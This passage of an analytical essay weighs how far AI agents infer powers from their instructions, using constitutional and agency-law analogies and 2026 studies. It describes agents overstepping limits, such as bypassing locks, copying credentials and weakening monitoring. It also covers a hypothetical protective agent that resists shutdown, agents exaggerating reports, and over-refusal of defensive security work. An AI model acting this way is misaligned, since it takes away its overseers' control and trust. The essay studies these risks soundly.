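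Riedl and Desai also find that the usual aims of AI training, which are to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, leave out loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500 and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. If the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller, the agent might buy there. The user gets what he asked for but may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. They therefore want developers to train agents to be loyal and to disclose whom they represent.

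The comparison with agency law is useful for interpreting instructions but weaker on enforcement. A human agent who guesses wrong may lose money, his job or his reputation. AI developers have to replace those penalties with training or outside controls.

### OpenAI's rules on scope

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025). Under the October 2025 version, a model should look past the literal wording of a request to its intent, but should pursue only goals that are "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". For example, if a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, the model may suggest a message but may not send one to the colleague.

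For longer tasks, the 2025 text required the model and user to share an understanding of which smaller goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking, the model proposes flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Once the user agrees to this scope, "no exceptions apply", even for an action that seems to be in the user's interest, though the model may ask for a wider scope.

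OpenAI was stricter about activities such as hacking, deception, creating further agents and acquiring resources, for which models needed explicit authorization. It also barred models from pursuing self-preservation, computing power or credentials as ends in themselves, and from acting as enforcers of law or morality. Models were to consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to act on that aim directly unless told to. Jefferson similarly read "general welfare" as a statement of purpose that gave Congress no separate power.

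Under the 2025 rules, a model has ordinary implied authority to fill in details within the agreed scope. At the edge of that scope, it needs express permission, and the list of dangerous activities works like a clear-statement rule.

OpenAI published a revised, reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. This addition moves the emphasis toward what the user would approve and resembles section 2.02's reliance on what the agent knows about the principal.

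The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and called them "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters because courts have developed implied authority mostly by deciding borderline cases.

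### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. The January 2026 version attributes most foreseeable unsafe behavior to a model's harmful values, limited knowledge or lack of wisdom. Anthropic therefore relies more on cultivating judgment than on a detailed procedure for agreeing on scope.

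Under the constitution, Claude should still act only within what its principals (Anthropic and the businesses and people who use the model) have asked and authorized it to do. It should not seek to gain or keep power in unauthorized ways. It should avoid taking, on its own initiative, high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

This is closest to a rule of doing what the principal would approve, and so to agency law. But "would prohibit if asked" permits more than section 2.01, which requires the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the action. For example, a user may have no view on whether an agent should reorganize a shared folder, and so would not prohibit it but does not want it either. The authorization requirement narrows this gap, provided the model does not treat the lack of an objection as permission.

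Neither company lets a model do whatever would be useful, a power that Hamilton and Marshall are often thought to have given Congress. But both rely on the model to recognize where its authority stops, and a model that misreads its instructions may also misread that limit.

### Authority that software can check

Engineers can avoid depending on the model's understanding by recording an agent's authority as a structured list instead of in ordinary language. The list names the resources, permitted operations and expiry time, and a separate program checks each action against it. OpenAI's 2025 text similarly suggested recording a task's scope with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time, and it required a timer after which the model must stop.

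Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent systems of this kind. A typical arrangement would combine several of their parts:

1. The user assigns a task, and the system creates a grant that lists what the agent may use and do.
2. The system gives the agent a digital token that carries those limits. The agent can pass a narrower token to a second agent, but not a broader one.
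3. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, the checking program compares the request with the grant.
4. The program blocks any request outside the grant or refers it to someone who can approve it.

At the third step, it makes no difference to argue that the action would help with the task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, favor checking at this point because the person who wants the task done, the model that picks the action and the software that holds the password may all be separate. An email can also contain text that tricks the model into using its owner's authority for a stranger. A check on the action itself can stop the resulting request even if the model has been fooled.

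Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed and send it to a named recipient. The entries in the table are estimates of how four rules would apply to steps such an assistant might take.

| Step | Express permission only | Whatever is useful | Whatever the user would approve | Machine-checked grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process the records on an outside company's server | No | Yes | Depends on how sensitive they are | Only if the grant allows that service |
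| Use the recipient's new address from a trusted directory | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Yes if the grant names the person, no if it names the old address |
| Get access to more records to improve the report | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Send the report after the user has dropped the project | Yes, on the words alone | No | No | Yes, until the grant expires or someone revokes it |

The last row shows how a precise grant can allow too much. A human agent loses authority when he should realize that the principal no longer wants the work done, but a token stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it. A short expiry time reduces the problem but interrupts long tasks more often.

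Written grants still require inference, because someone has to decide what to include. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates the task, since the agent may not discover which files or tools it needs until it starts. Some systems use a language model to choose permissions that match the task, and one selects those that cover the agent's proposed plan. In that system, an agent with an ambitious plan could receive broad authority, much as companies gained power by writing their own lists of objects, though the checks would still stop it from exceeding the plan later.

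A series of permitted actions can also add up to something nobody approved. An agent allowed to make small purchases could spend a great deal, and one allowed to send short extracts could disclose a whole file. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems. Some systems track an agent's history and budget for this reason, using aggregation to restrict power rather than extend it.

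### Blocked work against wrong guesses

Strict grants can stop an agent from doing something the user would have wanted. The agent can ask for permission, which delays the task and interrupts the user, but if the user is asleep, the task may fail. OpenAI warned in its 2025 text that asking for too many confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically. Developers may respond by granting broad access at the start, but Surapani and colleagues cite overprivileged tools as a recurring risk.

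Inferring permission does no harm when the agent guesses correctly, but it can do a lot when the agent guesses wrong. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that the user would approve an unlisted step. Asking causes a loss *d* in time and delay, while a wrong guess causes harm *h*. Acting without asking is better on average only if 0.05*h* is less than *d*, so *h* must be less than twenty times *d*. If a question takes $5 worth of the user's time, the agent should guess only when a mistake would do less than $100 of damage. The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, and an overconfident agent would underestimate the expected harm of guessing.

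This favors different rules for different actions. A model can reasonably infer permission to draft an email, because a draft is easy to undo. Sending the email, deleting a database or making a trade is harder to undo, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such tasks need stricter controls. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) would widen an agent's powers only where there is evidence that its limits hold, people can detect its failures and it can recover safely. In the work they reviewed, developers had added new kinds of actions faster than they had shown that agents could perform them reliably.

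Machine-checked grants seem the better choice for actions that are hard to reverse, provided someone other than the agent sets the limits. But they don't control whose interests the agent serves within those limits. In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, the purchases at $425 and $450 use the same tools and fall under the same $500 limit, so a program checking only those terms would allow either.

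## Whether an AI with a protective duty would infer the same powers

A purchase has a price limit and a point at which it is complete, so a program can check both. A duty to protect something usually has neither. Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent one instruction, to keep its patient records from loss. The agent can read the records and run the backup software, and the hospital has said nothing more about what it may do. The agent might then reason as follows:

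1. It cannot know whether the records are safe without checking, so it monitors the backups and the disks.
2. Attackers often enter a network through staff email, so it gets wider access and reads the email too.
3. Several copies are safer than one, so it stores and tests extra copies on spare computers that belong to the research department.
4. Staff delete records by mistake, so it presses managers to change the rules on who may edit them, and later on who may work unsupervised.
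5. Nobody would be watching the records if the hospital switched the agent off, so it tries to keep itself running.

Each step is a small extension of the one before it, as in the chain Madison described in 1791. But in the last step, the agent opposes the hospital that gave it the duty. The table gives estimates of how each step would fare under three tests.

| Step | Jefferson | Hamilton | Agency law |
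|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor backups and disks | Yes: the duty would be worthless without it | Yes | Yes: incidental to the task |
| Read staff email | No: backups protect the records without it | Probably yes, unless a privacy rule forbids it | Not without asking |
| Use the research computers | No, while the normal backups work | Yes: copies plainly relate to loss | Not without asking |
| Change staff rules | No | Yes for rules on deleting records, doubtful for rules on supervision | It may recommend changes but not impose them |
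| Resist being switched off | No: the hospital can find another guard | Only until the hospital orders it to stop | No: the hospital has withdrawn its authority |

Under Jefferson's test, the agent could infer no powers beyond monitoring. Agency law sets the same limit until the agent asks the hospital, because a reasonable contractor would know that a hospital wants to decide who reads its staff's email. Hamilton's test lets the agent go furthest, since it rules out a step only if someone has forbidden it or its link to the records is hard to see.

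Hamilton objected that Jefferson's test would make the existence of a power depend on circumstances. That is less of a defect for the hospital's agent. If a fire destroyed the backup system, the hospital would probably be glad for the agent to borrow a research computer overnight, and would want it back once the backup system worked again.

The argument that an AI would actually follow this chain has four premises:

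1. The duty names an end and not its means.
2. The agent treats useful means as permitted unless something forbids them.
3. Protecting almost anything makes information, resources and the agent's own continuity useful.
4. Nothing in the duty ends the chain.

The agent would take every step that nobody had forbidden if all four were always true. If they are true only some of the time, there is still a risk that it will take such steps, and the size of that risk depends on the model and on how the hospital sets it up.

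### An end without its means

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Overeager Coding Agents* that users who give an AI agent a goal rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to work out the limits from context. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some obvious trash and an old file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents they compared deleted that file.

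One objection to the premise is that an agent seldom gets a one-sentence instruction alone. It also has a set of tools, its developer's written rules and, in a hospital, policies on privacy and computer use. A grant checked by software could list every system the agent may access. The premise therefore holds for the instruction but may not hold for everything that governs the agent, and the hospital can largely decide how much to leave open.

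Stating the limits does help. Qu and colleagues ran 76 coding scenarios with and without a paragraph describing what the user had consented to. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1 percent for the Chinese model GLM-4.6. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand. When they also varied other features of the tasks at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

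Written limits probably help less with a duty to protect than with a request to tidy a folder, because the hospital has to foresee the dangers as well as the ways the AI might respond to them. Madison raised the same difficulty about constitutions.

### Whether useful means count as permitted

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recently tested the second premise in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They quote the Restatement's legal definition of agency and ask whether AI agents stay within the authority a user gives them. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. Nothing in the environment blocked the unauthorized action, and the agent could always finish the task without it.

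Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. In one task the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult an online forum. The agent fixed the error but also posted some of the user's sensitive code on the forum.

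Agents exceeded their authority at almost the same rate when the models reasoned at low effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent). They did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6 percent). An agent protecting the hospital's records could therefore go too far even if nobody was trying to mislead it, and longer reasoning might not prevent this.

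Zhang and colleagues built every task from a case where an agent had already gone too far, so the rate of violations in everyday use is probably lower than 19.2 percent. They still write as if a user who delegates five tasks should expect one violation.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make their test more realistic. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model play the user from there. They put three models through three situations, for 900 runs in all:

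- When the user only asked questions, the models edited files anyway in 6 to 31 percent of runs.
- When the model's own password failed and a colleague's was nearby, it used the colleague's in 1 to 6 percent of runs.
- When the file it needed to change was locked, it got around the lock in 87 to 94 percent of runs.

The low rate for the colleague's password may be misleading, because in some runs the model never came across it. The locked file is more informative. The lock could have been a prohibition, but the models usually described it as a fault to repair. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a protection and removed it anyway, calling the work a routine permission fix. This is worse than Hamilton's approach, in which a prohibition settles the matter.

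Lim and Neo then added a written rule against editing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the lock entirely, as the premise predicts for an agent that treats useful means as permitted until something forbids them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still got around the lock in 13 of 100 runs. In one run, it acknowledged "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded, "I need to work around it."

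Developers have reported similar behavior in their own documents, some of which Lim and Neo quote. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as excessively proactive. Anthropic reported "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" by Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded its authority "to keep a task running". In one case it copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. This incident resembles the hospital's instruction most closely, because the user had asked the model only to keep the job alive, and it inferred a power to move credentials from that duty.

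In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported, however, that the company did not consider the incidents among its most severe.

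### Agents that asked or stopped

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents stayed within their authority in about four-fifths of runs, even though the researchers had designed the tasks to tempt them to exceed it. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs, and 14.0 percent of those runs had violations, compared with 21.6 percent of the rest. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because a cautious model might both ask more and overstep less. But asking could prevent a violation directly, because the simulated user refused any unauthorized proposal.

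Qu and colleagues found a much larger gap between kinds of agent software. In OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, agents took out-of-scope actions in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but their three kinds of software differed by less than two percentage points. OpenHands' advantage therefore seems to depend on the tasks or on how the researchers configured the software, so a hospital could not count on getting it just by choosing OpenHands.

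Some newer models decline to overstep even when doing so would benefit them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gave pairs of agents separate jobs on a shared system where each could technically interfere with the other's work. In the most tempting version of one environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine of ten runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 combined runs, although Opus 5.5 may sometimes have recognized that it was being tested.

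About 88 percent of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28 percent mentioned the limits of their assignment. Either reason is enough to prevent a model from sabotaging another agent, because sabotage is plainly harmful. But reading staff email to catch an attack looks helpful to a model with a protective duty. If the model checks only whether an action would hurt someone, and not whether it is part of its job, it has less reason to refuse.

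The second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. Agents often infer limits that nobody has stated, and some ask what is allowed. The premise is most accurate when an obstacle looks like a technical fault and no written rule indicates otherwise. Such obstacles are common in the kind of work the hospital's agent would do.

### Information, resources and continuity

The idea behind the third premise predates today's AI agents. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that rational agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including their own preservation. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. His list of intermediate goals included surviving, acquiring resources, improving technology, thinking better and keeping one's present goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his claim that even agents with no basic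 wish to survive would often "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival".

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the idea. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best course of action for most possible goals tends to be one that keeps power (summarized in *Institutional AI*, 2026). To see why, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among nine others. If its goal assigns each of the ten outcomes an independent random value, shutting down is best only one time in ten. More generally, if an agent that keeps running can choose among *k* outcomes, shutting down is best for 1/(*k* + 1) of such goals.

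The hospital did not choose its agent's goal at random, however, so the result does not show what this agent would do. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the claim strong enough to support fears that AI will disempower humanity. But the hospital example depends on a much weaker claim, that more information, more computers and continued operation would each help with one particular duty.

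Information helps a guard notice more dangers. It also helps with most other tasks, which makes this step easy to take without noticing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The researchers wrote seven of them to go beyond the user's goals, including every action that looked at private data. In one, the assistant read the user's bank activity to help budget for a trip. Spare computers also help, because they can store more copies.

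The case for continuity is weaker. The hospital asked for its records to be kept safe, but didn't require that this agent do it. Staying on serves the duty only if the records are less likely to be lost with the agent running than if the hospital switches it off and uses something else. If the hospital wants to install a better model, the risk is probably lower after the switch, and a faithful agent should help with the change. To resist, the agent would have to believe that it guards the records better than the replacement the hospital chose, or that the changeover would endanger them.

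The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow drew a similar distinction in a general analysis. *The Veto Variable* reports that he found a bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on" and toward keeping one's desires. He found no such bias toward survival, and thought the odds of choices that promote it should be no better than even. On that view, the middle steps of the hospital chain are more likely than the last. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues in response that an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue any goal, so survival also keeps options open. That is a good reason for an agent to survive if nobody else shares its goal, but in this case the hospital shares the AI's goal.

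### What the tests of instrumental behavior found

Experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have produced self-preserving behavior in AI agents, including resistance to shutdown. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) notes that the settings were adversarial and attributes the behavior to pursuit of a goal rather than an instinct to survive. But goal pursuit may not explain some of the results. In one set of shutdown tests, researchers reported high rates of sabotage by models working on simple math problems, but a later analysis traced much of it to ambiguous instructions.

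*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a test designed to separate these explanations. The researchers gave ten models seven workplace tasks, such as submitting a computing job before a deadline or keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which might involve another team's money or the controls for shutting down the agent's machine. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

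Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent, a count that includes versions where the rules permitted it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the rates for the most relevant conditions, each with 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the approved procedure works | 1.9% |
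| The same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules permit it, but it does not help with the task | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid it, and the approved procedure does not work | 17.6% |

The drop from 8.1 to 0.5 percent is good evidence for the third premise. With permission held constant, the models almost never took the shortcut unless it was useful. This is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests these models do not collect extra powers for their own sake.

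The last row is the most worrying for the hospital. Models were about nine times as likely to break the rules when the approved procedure could not work. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm, the model had first tried that procedure and had opened a document that set out the limits. A hospital agent whose backups kept failing would be in a similar position.

### Where the duty would end

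Zhang and colleagues could test whether each of their tasks was complete, but no such test exists for keeping records from loss, because records that are safe tonight could still burn tomorrow.

A defender that learns from failure also has a reason to escalate. *BlueSTAR* (2026) compares two ways of defending a computer network against the same attack. A program with fixed responses did the same thing each time, and the attacker kept returning and moved through the network three times. A language model with a record of past actions inferred that the earlier response had failed. It then isolated a central server, accepting the interruption to service, and stopped the attacker's third move. The designers wanted this behavior, and nothing suggests the model exceeded its authority, but the same reasoning can justify a stronger measure after every failure.

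One good reply to the claim that nothing in the duty ends the chain is that the hospital keeps records for doctors to use, so an agent that locked everyone out would defeat the purpose of its task. Another is that agency law would count that purpose as part of the instruction even if nobody wrote it down.

The other reply is that protection has diminishing returns. Suppose each copy of the records has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.01³, or one in a million. A fourth copy adds almost no protection, so a sensible agent would stop at three. This reply is weak because it assumes the copies fail independently, when one attack or one careless administrator could destroy them all. Once the agent has enough copies, these shared causes of failure are the main remaining danger, and guarding against them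 would give the agent a reason to seek power over the staff's email and rules.

Danger does not seem to lead AI agents to infer broader powers as it has led governments to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that calling a task critical did not change the rate, and adding language about existential stakes lowered it slightly. This evidence is modest, because the tasks were short and nothing real was at risk, but it suggests that the hospital should worry more about how its agent behaves when ordinary methods fail than about how alarming its instructions sound.

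An agent can also stop when it has an acceptable way to report failure. In one task, two models had to keep a cloud service running but were 500 credits short, and only the finance department could approve a transfer from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 moved the credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later.

The researchers then repeated three of the tasks with the two Gemini models and a blocked procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the models of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when the prompt stated the limit. A tool for reporting a blocked task had the same effect. With such a tool, the hospital's agent could fulfill its duty by telling someone that the records were at risk.

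That solution depends on honest reports. Kanchi tested software to stop agents from acting on each other's work, and it prevented all direct interference. But in a few runs an agent exaggerated the seriousness of its own incident to get ahead in a shared queue, and once this made the other agent miss its deadline. The software allowed this because each agent had authority to describe its own work. A hospital agent that could only issue warnings could still gain influence over staff policy by overstating the danger. Justice Jackson suspected presidents with emergency powers of the same thing.

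### The missing test

No published evaluation appears to have given an AI agent a narrow duty to protect something and then measured which further powers it inferred. The closest is one of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, in which the agent had to preserve an AI model's training run before an automatic system ended it to save money. The agent could save the run's progress, export the results or ask for more time, or it could take a shortcut and disable the cost and shutdown controls. Models seldom took the shortcut. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 shortcuts, in 960 runs. But the duty lasted for one short session and had a clear finish, so the agent had little opportunity to infer one power from another.

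*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) includes a test that is closer in spirit to a protective duty, though its form is less similar. The prompt describes an AI that helps organize a conference on climate change and has to ensure the greatest positive effect. The AI learns that some influential skeptics plan to attend and might disrupt the event. The model only has to describe how it would handle this, and the goal is much broader than keeping records.

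A protective role might make a model infer fewer powers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused many legitimate requests from people defending computer systems, including 43.8 percent of those about making a system harder to attack. It also suggests that telling a model it is an authorized security agent may increase refusals, because attackers make similar claims. An agent that refused this kind of work would leave the hospital's records exposed without exceeding its authority.

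A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give two groups of AI agents the same records, tools and rules, then tell one group to protect the records from loss and the other to copy them every night. They could run both groups for several weeks, occasionally make the backups fail, and count the systems each group entered and the permissions it sought. If the protective group entered more systems or sought more permissions, the duty would be part of the cause. Existing results cannot separate that effect from a general tendency to do more than users ask.

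### How an AI's position differs from a government's

Presidents and legislators can gain votes, fame or a larger office by reading their powers broadly. The hospital's agent gains none of these, so one of the usual explanations for the growth of government doesn't apply to it. Training might still lead it to read its powers broadly. A model that earns high scores for finishing difficult tasks may learn to push past obstacles, and Moonshot suspected that training on long tasks had made Kimi K3 too proactive. People around the agent could also gain from a broad reading. A company that charges by use, for example, could profit from wider access.

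American federal power grew slowly, through decisions that judges had to explain and critics could attack. More than a century passed between *McCulloch* in 1819 and *Darby*, which upheld federal wage rules in 1941. An agent could go through all five steps of the hospital chain in an afternoon, possibly without anyone reading its reasons. Its earlier actions don't give it authority for later ones, but there is a risk that a password it has saved, or access that nobody remembers to remove, will work much like a precedent.

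The agent also has no equivalent of the states, the courts and the president, which have independent powers and a motive to resist Congress. Developers often use other AI models to monitor their agents, but a monitor with similar training may accept the same excuses. But the hospital can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off at once, while a citizen who objects to a federal law has to win a lawsuit or an election.

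Many copies of one model can run at once, and they will tend to read similar instructions in similar ways. Suppose each hospital runs one copy, which exceeds its authority on one day in a thousand. A single hospital would have about a 31 percent chance of at least one incident in a year, since 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ is about 0.31. Across a thousand hospitals, there would be an average of one incident a day. Small uses of other people's computers would also add up, as Filburn's wheat did, although each hospital would see only its own. Because the copies share one model, a developer can correct them all with one update.

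Training can change how a model reads the same instruction. The change seems to have been an improvement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two newer Claude models that Kanchi tested, but it can also be for the worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. IT Brief New Zealand reported that earlier systems had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use.

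A developer can change how a model interprets "keep the records from loss" in a single update, perhaps without knowing it. A hospital would need to retest its agent after each new version.
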